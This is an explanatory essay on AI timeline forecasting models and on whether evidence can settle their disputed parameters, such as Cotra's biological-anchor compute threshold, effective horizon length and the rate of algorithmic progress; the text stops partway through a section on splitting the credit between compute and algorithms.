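# Can evidence settle the disputed parameters of AI timeline models?

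## Timeline models, their parameters, and what it takes for evidence to settle one

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some milestone. The milestone may be narrow, such as software that can do all the programming at an AI company, or broad, such as transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Forecasters have long built timelines by polling experts or using their own judgment. Since 2020, several have also used timeline models, which calculate the probability of reaching the milestone by each date from assumptions about computing power, algorithms and automation. A model's parameters are the numbers its user has to supply.

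Polls alone leave a lot unexplained. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 when the question was about machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 when it was about the full automation of labour. With a model, readers can at least see how a date was calculated. Two people who disagree can run the same equations with their own numbers and find out which number accounts for their different results.

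### Five models and how they descend from one another

The later models all build on *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a report by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative system. Training is the phase in which a neural network learns from data, and researchers measure the computation it takes in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. Cotra weighed six hypotheses that tie this amount to something biological, such as the computing a brain does over a lifetime, and combined them into a subjective probability distribution over the training compute that would suffice with 2020 algorithms. She then estimated how fast better algorithms would lower the requirement and when somebody could afford the computation still needed. She released the draft in a post titled *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020),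 with a tool that let readers see other people's values for its parameters.

In Cotra's model, AI does none of the research. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, let AI do part of it in his Full Takeoff Model, which joins Cotra's framework to economists' models of automation (*Description of the Full Takeoff Model*). *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson 2023) estimates the time between AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that can do all of them. Davidson's best guess was that AI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute to do all of these tasks as to do 20% of them. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a base year. A simple calculation in which humans do all the research gives eight years. The full model, in which AI takes over part of the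 research, gives about five years with his best-guess parameters and a median of three years over many runs with randomly drawn parameters. By Davidson's comparison, his median date for AI that can do all cognitive tasks was 2043 and Cotra's framework gave 2053, although both used the same distribution for training compute. The ten-year difference comes from the speed-up through automation, higher assumed spending, and letting developers use more compute to run the AI after training it.

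The research group Epoch AI programmed Davidson's model and put it on a web page, *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, where visitors can enter their own values. It then built its own model, *GATE* (2025), which covers the whole economy. In GATE, investment pays for chips and research, which increase effective compute. Effective compute determines the share of labour tasks that AI can do, and part of the extra output is reinvested. Full automation occurs by default at 10^36.5 FLOP of effective compute, a value Epoch AI took from Cotra's report. Users can set it anywhere between 10^33 and 10^41.

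The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published its *AI Futures Model* in December 2025. The group traces its approach back through Davidson and Cotra to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 forecast human-level AI by estimating when computers would match the brain's operations per second. (He got 2010, and in 1999 revised it to 2040.) The model sets the required effective compute by extrapolating AI time horizons instead of using the brain as a yardstick. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, publishes these figures. The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs. The model then tracks research taste, the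 skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results, up to and beyond the level of the best human researcher. The group has revised its forecasts repeatedly, most recently in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026).

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, found it hard to understand and too sensitive to a few of them. Changing the one for whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (METR, 2026), which he says took about fifteen hours, uses eight parameters. It leaves out time horizons and research taste and makes several deliberately cautious assumptions. In its median run, AI still does more than 99% of AI research and development in 2032.

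### The skeleton they share

In all five models, effective compute grows, and the milestone arrives when it crosses a threshold. The four models after Cotra's add a feedback loop in which AI speeds up this growth before the threshold is reached. In GATE, automation enriches the economy, which pays for research, while in the other three models AI does some of the research itself.

Kwa gives the research part in its barest form. Leaving automation aside for a moment, it is

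S′ = L^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

S is software efficiency, measured as how many times more a unit of compute can do than in the base year, and S′ is the rate at which S rises. L is research labour and C is the compute available for research. The exponent α expresses how much extra labour speeds up progress. At α = 0.2, doubling the workforce speeds it up by 15%. The exponent ζ does the same for compute. β expresses how much harder improvements get as researchers use up the easy ones. The equation multiplies powers of its inputs, a form economists call Cobb-Douglas.

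Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate, S′/S = L^α · C^ζ · S^(−β). With the same people and chips, growth therefore slows as the software improves. Kwa lets β range from 0.3 to 1. If software becomes a hundred times as efficient, then at β = 0.3 the growth rate falls to a quarter of what it was, and at β = 1 it falls to a hundredth.

AI enters the model through L. If AI can do a fraction f of the research tasks, fast enough that they never delay the rest, human researchers move to the remaining tasks and L becomes L/(1−f). At f = 0.5, the labour on each remaining task doubles. At f = 0.99 it grows a hundredfold, but with α = 0.2 research becomes only two and a half times as fast, because the amount of compute hasn't changed. As the logarithm of effective compute rises, f rises along an S-shaped curve. This creates a feedback loop in which better software increases automation, which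 speeds up research and improves software further. The steepness of the curve is another parameter. In Kwa's range, effective compute has to grow by a factor of between 4.5 and 67 to raise automation from 50% to 73%.

### Where the values come from

The modellers acknowledge that they had little evidence for many of the values they chose for α, β, ζ, the threshold and the other parameters. The AI Futures Project writes that only some of its values are "grounded in empirical data; the rest are intuitive guesses", and invites readers who disagree to change them. Kwa calls his own values "basically educated guesses", taken from other timeline models and from asking around. Davidson described guesses about his 10,000-fold gap as "weakly informed by evidence" from machine learning and biology, and thought anything from tenfold to a hundred-million-fold plausible. Epoch AI reports in *GATE* that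 it has only weak evidence for its own version of this gap.

Even when a parameter's value is based on data, the data may be about something else. Epoch AI relied on an estimate from Stockfish, a chess program, for how much extra researchers speed up AI software progress, because Stockfish had by far the best data.

Modellers also choose the equations, and changing them can move a forecast further than changing the parameter values. When the AI Futures Project replaced its *AI 2027* model in December 2025, its median forecast for full coding automation moved three to five years later. The group attributed more of its change of view to better modelling than to new evidence. One fault in the old model was that it treated each software improvement as no harder than the last (β = 0 in the notation above). Nobody had chosen this value or noticed that the model contained it, so debating the listed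 parameters could not have corrected it.

### What it means for evidence to settle a parameter

A forecaster's prior is the probability they give to each value of a parameter before seeing a piece of evidence. Under Bayes' rule, the forecaster updates by multiplying the prior odds on a claim by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a believer gives odds of 9:1 (90%) that fully automated AI research would keep speeding itself up, and a doubter gives 1:9 (10%). A study then reports a result that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The believer should move to 27:1 (about 96%) and the doubter to 1:3 (25%). Both have reasoned correctly from the same study, but they are still 71 percentage points apart, down from 80. Bringing the doubter to 9:1, where the believer started, takes a factor of 81, which means four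 independent studies of the same strength that all support the claim. Four papers about one benchmark would not be enough, because they would not be independent.

A parameter counts as settled when evidence has brought people who started with very different estimates to nearly the same value. How close their estimates must be depends on how much the parameter affects the forecast date. In Kwa's model, β and the steepness of the automation curve affect the date most. The split between labour and compute hardly matters because both grow fast over the years in question, so a forecaster who only wants the date from that model could leave the split unsettled.

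The arithmetic also assumes that believer and doubter agree on the factor of three, and often they don't. One may read a benchmark score as a sign of real ability while the other thinks the score would have been the same with or without that ability. For the second person, the factor is one and the odds don't change. This may partly explain why, as Sarma and colleagues write, people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

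A parameter is identifiable when different values of it predict different observations, so that enough data could tell the values apart. For some parameters, different values predict the same observations, so any amount of data would multiply everyone's odds between those values by one, leaving the odds unchanged.

GATE's software equation is a good example. It has a single input, research spending, with an exponent λ, and a second exponent φ that corresponds to β. If research input grows at a steady rate, software efficiency grows in the long run at λ/φ times that rate, so only the ratio of the exponents affects the result. Epoch AI estimates this ratio at about 1.25 when the input is researchers' labour. If that labour grows by 20% a year, software efficiency grows by 25% a year, whether λ is 0.4 and φ is 0.32 or both are twice as large. Epoch AI therefore treats the ratio as the reliable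 estimate, takes a λ of 0.4 from the chess program and calculates φ by division.

A sudden change in research input would distinguish the two cases. If the input doubled overnight, the growth rate of software would jump by 32% with λ at 0.4 and by 74% with λ at 0.8, then fall back faster in the second case. Rapid automation of research would be such a change, so predicting its effects requires knowing each exponent separately. Decades of smooth growth beforehand would reveal little beyond their ratio.

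Waiting for more data does not always narrow a forecast either. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should narrow its forecast for the Automated Coder. The project answered that it should in expectation, but that the uncertainty could easily grow. If progress looks slower than expected, the probability spreads over more distant years, when compute and the research workforce also grow more slowly.

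### Five questions to ask of each parameter

Whether evidence can settle a given parameter comes down to five questions.

1. Does the parameter have a meaning apart from the model? The number of researchers at a company does. Effective compute is murkier. To find that new software gets equal results from less compute, one needs a measure of results, and a different measure may give a different gain. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede the point about their own model, and add that treating training compute as a single number that determines capability looks increasingly doubtful. Forecasters who mean different things by a parameter have nothing to settle yet.

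2. Does anything observable today depend on it? The part of the AI Futures Model that deals with coding needs a value for coding uplift, the factor by which AI now speeds up programmers' work, and researchers can at least try to measure that. It also needs the level of capability at which AIs could replace the programmers entirely, and no company has got there. In the version of the model that its makers introduced in August 2026 and now prefer, they infer this level from how fast uplift is growing, as the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains.

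3. Do rival values predict different data before the milestone? In *GATE*, on the default settings, AI can do 10% of labour tasks until effective compute reaches about 10^30.5 FLOP. From there the share climbs in a straight line, on a logarithmic scale, until it reaches 100% at the point of full automation. Imagine two users who agree on where the climb starts, while one puts full automation at 10^34 and the other at 10^40. Up to the start of the climb they predict exactly the same share of automated tasks, and no record of automation from those years could favour either. Past it they part quickly: every tenfold increase in effective compute adds 26 percentage points for one user and 9 for the other.

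4. Can outsiders get the data? The figure that bears most directly on the feedback loop is how much of AI research AI already does, and the companies doing that research are best placed to know it. Sarma and colleagues warn that competition and fear of regulators may keep companies from sharing such figures, and that outsiders who try to infer them from indirect signs will do far worse. They also find that the influential models lack independent validation, which is hard to supply without the data.

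5. Does the answer hold beyond the range that anyone has measured? The AI Futures Project offers a rule of thumb, that a trend will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. On that basis the group is content to extend METR's time-horizon trend for a few years and would not confidently extend it for thirty, although some of its simulations run into the 2050s and later. The feedback loop is worse off, because it has barely any past to extend. Kwa would have liked to test his model against the years before 2026 and concluded that he probably could not: AI automated very little research before 2025, and automation is the main effect in the model.

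## The training compute that transformative AI would need with 2020 algorithms

Cotra made the first detailed estimate of the effective compute threshold, expressed as the compute needed to train a transformative model with 2020 architectures and algorithms. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, she said that once copies of such a model were at work everywhere, the economy would double about every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. Her compute estimate spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

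### From one brain to a training run

Cotra started from a colleague's estimate. Joe Carlsmith had estimated that the brain performs between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP per second, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), a long review of the report. The central figure is 10^15, because the brain has about 10^15 synapses, each fires about once a second, and one firing is roughly equivalent to one FLOP. Engineers tend to do somewhat worse than evolution (a camera is bulkier than an eye and sees less), so Cotra assumed that a transformative model would need ten times the central figure, or 10^16 FLOP per second.

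That is only the compute needed to run the model. Training takes far more, and Cotra's six hypotheses, the biological anchors, are ways of estimating how much more.

Two of Cotra's anchors count computation that has already happened in nature. The lifetime anchor starts from the 10^24 FLOP that a brain performs in a billion seconds, about 32 years, as a person grows into a productive adult. Cotra multiplied this by a thousand because machines learn much more slowly than children, which gives a median of 10^27 FLOP. DeepMind's AlphaStar, for example, practised the computer game StarCraft for 400,000 years of playing time, while human professionals need a few years. The evolution anchor covers every nervous system since the first animals with neurons. Cotra treated the average ancestor as a nematode worm performing 10^4 FLOP per second, put the population at 10^21 and multiplied by 10^16 seconds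 of evolution, which gives 10^41 FLOP. Epoch AI notes that Google's PaLM, a large language model from 2022, took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, nearly 17 orders of magnitude less than the evolution anchor.

The other four anchors rely on a formula drawn from experience with neural networks:

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the compute the model uses per subjective second, which is the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. P is the number of adjustable values in the network. K·P^α is the number of data points needed to set those values. Cotra uses a K of about 1,700 and an α of about 0.8, so a network ten times as large needs about six times as many data points. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience that yield one useful learning signal.

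Cotra's central values for a network a little larger than a brain are F = 10^16 and P = 3 × 10^14. The network then needs about 6.5 × 10^14 data points, and training takes about 6.5 × 10^30 FLOP for every second of H. The three neural-network anchors differ only in H. For the genome anchor, Cotra kept the same F, varied H from one to 32 years, and replaced P with the 750 million bytes of the human genome. The rationale is that evolution searched through compact genomes that build brains, a much smaller search than one through all possible brains.

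| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation up to age 32, times 1,000 | 10^27 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | H from 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many adjustable values as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | H from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | H from 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
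| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these is enough | | | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's probabilities that each anchor is the right one. She told Filan that choosing them was the "most subjective and fraught part of the exercise", and that nearly all the criticism she received was about them. Some critics thought the lifetime anchor would prove right, while others thought training would need at least close to the evolution anchor's compute. When she gave all the anchors equal weight, the median date hardly moved, but the probability of transformative AI within five or ten years changed a lot.

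Cotra assigned the last 10% of her probability to the possibility that even as much computation as evolution used would not be enough, in which case she assumed there would be no transformative AI this century. She thought 25% was defensible but saw no good argument for 50%. By her estimate, AlphaStar's entire training took less computation than one second of evolution, yet it plays StarCraft far better than a jellyfish would. Evolution also wasted computation, because its populations were much larger than the search required and its signal of which animals were fitter was very noisy.

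*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects critics' responses to that upper end. One critic wanted to include the compute needed to simulate the whole Earth molecule by molecule, which raises the figure to 10^60. Another started from the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun and got 10^45. Ahuja and Schmidt redid that second calculation using the efficiency of real brains and bodies instead of the theoretical limit, and got 2 × 10^40 to 6 × 10^40, slightly below Cotra's figure. The disagreement was about what a rerun of evolution would have to include, not about any measurement.

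### Why effective horizon length was a judgement

H multiplies everything else in the formula. With Cotra's central values, a horizon of half a minute gives 2 × 10^32 FLOP, nine hours gives 2 × 10^35 and a year gives 2 × 10^38. Her medians, which she calculated by drawing every input from a range, are two to twenty times lower. She considered anything from one second to several years plausible and named H as her biggest source of uncertainty. It was also the part that technical reviewers disputed most, according to *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), a summary by Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy.

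The difficulty is deciding what counts as one data point, because feedback takes longer on some tasks than on others. A language model gets feedback on each word it predicts immediately, while a program playing StarCraft gets it after a ten-minute game. A student may work for an hour on a mathematics problem before looking up the answer, and in natural selection the feedback depends on whether an animal reproduces.

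Cotra's argument for a long horizon starts from the premise that a transformative model would have to learn unfamiliar skills about as efficiently as a person. Models trained with 2020 methods were nowhere near that efficient. OpenAI's GPT-3 had processed the equivalent of 3,000 years of reading and was still much less useful than a human in almost any job that involves language. People probably owe their ability to learn to natural selection, which gave feedback about once a generation. A training process that has to produce the same ability might also need months or years of experience per data point.

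This could be wrong in several ways. Human trainers can reward behaviour that they expect to have good results later, as parents do with homework, so the model need not wait for those results. A long chain of reasoning may consist of short steps that a model can learn one by one. Skills from short tasks may carry over to long ones, or the long-range part of a task may be simple enough to learn from a few examples. OpenAI's program for the game Dota learned with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game takes about twenty, and won largely through fast tactical play.

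Cotra tried to model a mixture of skills in which a fraction q of the training data goes to one-second skills, the same fraction of the remainder to ten-second skills, and so on up to a billion seconds. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years, about 150,000 times as long, if q is 0.2. Nobody had any data on q. Cotra wrote that she first leaned towards long horizons but became very unsure after talking it over with others.

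In one case, people could check the anchors' predictions in 2020. Cotra estimated that training a network a tenth the size of a mouse brain to learn new video games as fast as a person, with a horizon of one hour, would take 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or about $200 million. If the number of values to learn depended on the genome instead, training would cost two or three million dollars. Researchers had tried to train such fast learners without much success, and Cotra counted this against the genome anchor. The failure did not help estimate H, because nobody would have expected success yet if training cost $200 million.

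Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) argues that later evidence has settled part of the question. METR's measurements show AI completing tasks that take people hours, so the review considers the anchor based on seconds ruled out. It also doubts that years are necessary, since most human projects can be divided into shorter ones. But METR measures how long a task an AI can complete, whereas H is how much experience it needs per learning signal. If anything, a model that learned mainly by predicting the next word and can now do hours of work is evidence for a short horizon, though even that inference is shaky because companies now also train their models directly on longer tasks.

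### Models that fall short

Nobody will ever train a 2020 architecture on 10^30 FLOP or more, because by the time a company can afford that much computation, it will have better algorithms. Forecasters can instead observe a series of ever larger training runs. None has yet produced a transformative model, so each run is evidence against compute requirements up to its own size.

Cotra applied this reasoning from the start. Training AlphaStar had taken about 10^23 FLOP and cost around a million dollars. She reasoned that if that were enough for a transformative model, some company would surely have built one. She therefore gave values below 10^23 a probability of zero, left the probabilities of those above 10^27 alone, and reduced the probabilities in between on a sliding scale. This removed about 30% of the probability in the lifetime anchor, raising its median to 10^28, and about 10% in the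 short-horizon anchor. The other anchors lost less than 5% each.

A made-up example shows how little effect such a cut has at higher amounts of compute. Two forecasters each divide their probability among four ranges of training compute. Then a training run equivalent to 10^28 FLOP with 2020 algorithms produces a model that is plainly not transformative. Both forecasters rule out the lowest range and scale up the other three so that they add up to 100%.

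| FLOP needed | Anna before | Anna after | Ben before | Ben after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 to 10^28 | 40% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 10^28 to 10^32 | 30% | 50% | 20% | 22% |
| 10^32 to 10^36 | 20% | 33% | 30% | 33% |
| 10^36 to 10^40 | 10% | 17% | 40% | 44% |

If each spreads the probability evenly within each range, Anna's median rises from about 10^29 to 10^32 and Ben's from about 10^34.7 to 10^35.3. Their medians are now closer, mostly because Anna had put more probability below 10^28. But she still thinks the second range is three times as likely as the top one, and he still thinks it is half as likely, because the failed run was equally probable under every value above 10^28.

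Even the position of the cut is uncertain, because companies' training runs no longer use 2020 algorithms. If the largest run of 2020 used 10^23 FLOP and compute grows 3.6-fold a year, the rate that Astral Codex Ten quotes from Epoch AI's data, the largest run after six years uses about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Multiplying by the gain from better algorithms converts this to 2020 terms. The result is about 10^27 FLOP at the 30% a year that the review attributes to Cotra, and more than 10^29 at Epoch AI's threefold a year. The higher figure is past the median of the lifetime anchor and within two orders of magnitude of the short-horizon median. How much of Cotra's distribution the same training runs can rule out therefore depends heavily on another parameter, the rate of algorithmic progress.

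Nobody can be sure straight away that the latest model is not transformative, because Cotra defined the term by a model's effect on growth, and companies need time to put a new model to work. A model trained in 2020 would have met her definition if the economy had doubled by about 2024. A simple cut also treats a model that almost qualifies the same as one that is nowhere close. To use that difference, a forecaster needs some idea of how ability rises with compute, which the anchors do not supply.

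### Whether the brain is any guide

Some critics think no amount of work on the anchors would help. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary dialogue by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, opens with Moravec's forecast of human-level AI in 2010. In 2008, supercomputers reached the speed Moravec had specified, but human-level AI did not follow. Yudkowsky argues that the date depends on how much compute is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much compute a mind requires at each level of knowledge. In his view, forecasters can graph the available compute but know almost nothing about how much a mind would require.

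In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Yudkowsky compares computation with electricity. The brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, because people know how differently brains and chips use energy. He says that brains and chips will also use computation differently, and that computation only seems a better measure than energy because we understand it less.

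Yudkowsky is confident that someone who really understood the problem could build a mind as capable as a human's with less computation than the brain uses. A chip can perform billions of steps in sequence each second, while a neuron fires a few hundred times at most, and evolution has had little time to refine general intelligence. He expects AI to come from methods that nobody knows yet, by a shorter route than Cotra's.

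Karnofsky replied that he would take an analysis based on watts seriously if AI improved steadily as its power use rose, if it showed insect-like abilities at about the power level of an insect, and if there were no better candidate to measure. He thought computation met these conditions. In his summary, the largest models before 2020 were roughly the size of a honeybee's brain, and an Open Philanthropy intern who compared the two found that AI could probably match the bee's most impressive abilities. Astral Codex Ten was less sure how to compare a bee's abilities with an AI's, and asked, "Impressive at what? Winning multiplayer online games? Stinging people?"

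Cotra had answered part of the objection before the essay appeared. She told Filan that the older forecasts came out too early because they estimated the cost of a computer as powerful as the brain but left out the cost of searching for the program to run on it, which her report set out to estimate. She also thought the obvious alternative, extrapolating from how impressive AI seems, was worse because people who do this cannot agree on a scale. She had heard forecasts ranging from a couple of years to a thousand.

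Daniel Kokotajlo, now of the AI Futures Project, would have put less weight on brain-sized networks, but he defended the question of how much compute transformative AI would need with 2020 algorithms. He asked people to imagine what developers could build with 2020 methods and 10^35 FLOP. He thought this would probably be enough for transformative AI and invited doubters to name the obstacle.

These replies make a fair case for measuring compute. They give less support to Cotra's particular numbers, because AI could improve steadily with compute whether the threshold was 10^28 or 10^38. The record since then also supports her focus on compute more than her numbers. Astral Codex Ten observes that progress has stayed smooth and that no new paradigm has replaced deep learning. Cotra expected both, but Yudkowsky was closer on the date.

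Some commenters on the essay wondered whether "the compute needed with 2020 algorithms" means anything definite. Vanessa Kosoy asked if support vector machines, which predate the deep-learning boom, could match modern image recognition with any amount of compute. Mark Xu answered that each algorithm benefits from more compute up to some point and gains little beyond it, and that better algorithms mainly raise that point. Paul Christiano wrote that modern chess software could have won the 1995 computer championship with a fiftieth of the winner's compute. But he thought more compute would not bring old software up to the standard of 2015: "you basically just can't scale old algorithms up to modern performance".

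If the algorithms of 2020 also stop improving with more compute before they reach the transformative level, Cotra's parameter is astronomically large or has no value at all, even if transformative AI is only a few years away. Xu suggested extrapolating the trend in the exchange rate between later compute and 2020 compute, but Kosoy saw no reason why such a relation should hold across very different algorithms. At best, then, the parameter has a definite meaning only over the range where old and new methods can do the same things.

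### What the tournament forecasters changed

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Some questions resembled inputs to Cotra's model, and Hadshar ran the model with the answers in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. Each question she used had been answered by 31 or 32 superforecasters.

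| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 in 2025 | 7 × 10^17 in 2024 |
| Years for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Years for that cost to double | 2.5 | 8.4 |
| Years for algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2 to 3.5 | 1.6 |

The questions did not match exactly; the one about algorithms, for example, concerned a single image-recognition benchmark. With the superforecasters' answers, the probability that somebody can afford the necessary compute by 2050 drops from 46% to about 20%, and the median date moves from 2050 to about 2090. That median date is 2065 at one end of the 90% confidence interval for the superforecasters' medians and some time after 2100 at the other. The largest part of the difference comes from how fast spending grows.

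Evidence on several of these inputs arrived quickly. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of the most expensive training run so far already exceeded what the superforecasters expected for the end of 2024, and its estimate of FLOP per dollar was outside their 90% interval. Hadshar found this striking because the superforecasters had made their forecasts after Cotra did, and for an earlier date.

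Her comparison takes Cotra's distribution for the training requirement as given, because the tournament had no question about it. Such a question would have been hard to write, since organisers need an outcome to score the answers against. The superforecasters evidently disagreed with the model's overall result. With their own inputs, it gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but they gave 3.75% when asked directly, in a question that defined transformative AI as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. Their answers also depended on the wording, since they put the chance that "advanced AI" exists by 2060 at 50%, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

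### What replaced the anchors

Ahuja and Schmidt thought in 2023 that Cotra's report had become less informative than two years earlier. Forecasters could by then extrapolate from the observed growth in AI's abilities, so they had less need for a rough starting estimate from biology. Epoch AI had built a model of this kind, the Direct Approach. It estimates the compute requirement from scaling laws, which are the measured relation between a network's training compute and its prediction errors. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* gives the model's median date for transformative AI as 2036.

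The AI Futures Model uses time horizons instead of the brain. These change with every new AI system, so even a system that falls short shows how far short it fell. The modelers still have to judge which level on the trend is high enough.

Faster growth in effective compute has made this parameter less important to the forecast date. The medians of the short-horizon and long-horizon anchors are seven orders of magnitude apart. Effective compute would take 12 to 13 years to grow by that much at the 3.6-fold annual rate that Astral Codex Ten says Cotra and Davidson expected. At the 10.7-fold rate in Epoch AI's figures, it would take about seven years, if companies can sustain that pace.

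GATE still depends on Cotra's numbers. Its default threshold lies between her medium-horizon and long-horizon medians, and users can set it anywhere from 10^33 FLOP to exactly her figure for the evolution anchor. This range excludes the medians of her lifetime and short-horizon anchors. She gave those two anchors a quarter of the total weight.

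## How fast algorithms improve

Each year, developers need less compute to train a model of a given ability. The rate of algorithmic progress is the factor by which that compute falls in a year. If some ability took 9 × 10^24 FLOP last year and takes 3 × 10^24 now, the rate is threefold per year. Timeline models multiply this rate by the growth in training compute to get the growth in effective compute.

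Published estimates of how fast algorithms improve differ widely, even though this looks like the easiest parameter to measure, since researchers can compare models from different years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives twofold to sixfold a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, quotes estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. Better algorithms alone would multiply effective compute by about a thousand in ten years at the twofold rate and in twenty months at the sixtyfold rate.

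### Cotra's forecast and the outcome

In a passage that Astral Codex Ten reprints, Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on the rate of algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model. She relied mostly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained image-recognition networks that dated from 2012 to 2019, stopping each one when it matched the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 network. The best 2019 network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had used. The compute required had halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68% a year.

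Cotra then lengthened the halving time to between two and three and a half years, because researchers had been able to optimise directly for the image benchmark but could not do so for a transformative model that did not exist yet. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She saw "massive room for judgment" in the size of the adjustment and expected many readers to change it.

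Cotra's halving times correspond to gains of 22% to 41% a year, so Astral Codex Ten's figure of 30% summarizes her estimate fairly. The 200% that it gives as the true rate is less certain. That figure is Epoch AI's threefold a year, which matches the central estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a study of 231 models from 2012 to 2023. With updated data, the 95% interval around that estimate runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year, according to Anson Ho's 2026 review for Epoch AI. Even the bottom of that interval is above Cotra's range, so her estimate was probably too low, but it is hard to say by how much.

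The error had a large effect on the forecast date. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold, while Epoch AI's figure was 10.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of that gap, and faster growth in physical compute accounts for the rest. When John Crox, who wrote a report card on Davidson's model, reran it with Epoch AI's numbers, the date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

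### Easy tests and hard tests

Astral Codex Ten attributes Cotra's low figure to the choice of AlexNet, which was an easy standard to match. The evidence comes from *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022), which fitted an equation relating the accuracy of image-recognition networks to their compute, data and date. The paper then calculated how fast the compute needed to reach different levels of accuracy falls.

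| Images classified correctly | Months to halve the compute | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 | 2.9-fold |
| 80% | 6.7 | 3.5-fold |
| 84% | 5.4 | 4.7-fold |
| 88% | 0.67 | about 250,000-fold |

An old network can meet an easy standard with somewhat more compute, so better algorithms save little. To meet a hard standard, it might need an astronomical amount, and then nearly all the improvement counts as algorithmic progress in the calculation. The last row mostly reflects how hard it was for old networks to reach 88% at all, so it doesn't show what anyone could achieve in a year.

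But AlexNet classified about 63% of images correctly, and near that level the table still gives a halving time of under eight months, half of what Hernandez and Brown found, so the easy standard can't be the whole explanation. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest another reason for the gap: Hernandez and Brown rebuilt the old networks with modern software, which may have improved them and hidden some of the progress. Erdil and Besiroglu's overall estimate is a halving every nine months, or 2.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.

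### Splitting the credit between compute and algorithms

Researchers have mostly estimated algorithmic progress in language models from models that companies have already released. The simplest method is to pick a level of ability and plot how much training compute successive models needed to reach it. Few models are at any one level, so the estimated rate of progress can be absurd. The Epoch AI review gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall more than 200 million-fold in a year.

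The other method fits an equation to many models at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of ability. They assumed that

ability = k · log(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they compared small and large models from the same family, which share algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute requirement falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k).

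Their central values, 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, imply about a sixfold improvement a year. But the estimate varies by model family, from fourfold for Llama 2 and fivefold for the first Llama models to twentyfold for Llama 3.1. They could not explain the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to discard it. When they estimated k from all models together, the rate fell to about threefold. They expected that estimate to be too low, because later models have both more compute and better algorithms, and the fit attributes some of the gains from algorithms to compute.

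The same problem arises whenever compute and algorithms both improve at steady rates. On a logarithmic scale each is a straight line, and so is their sum. Suppose time horizons double every seven months and training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, close to the actual rates since 2019. If ten times the compute would double a model's time horizon with its algorithms unchanged, algorithms must have improved more than elevenfold a year to account for the rest. If it would quadruple the time horizon, algorithms need to have improved only 1.6-fold a year to produce exactly the same history.

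Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, write the relation as

g_A = g_Y / γ − g_C

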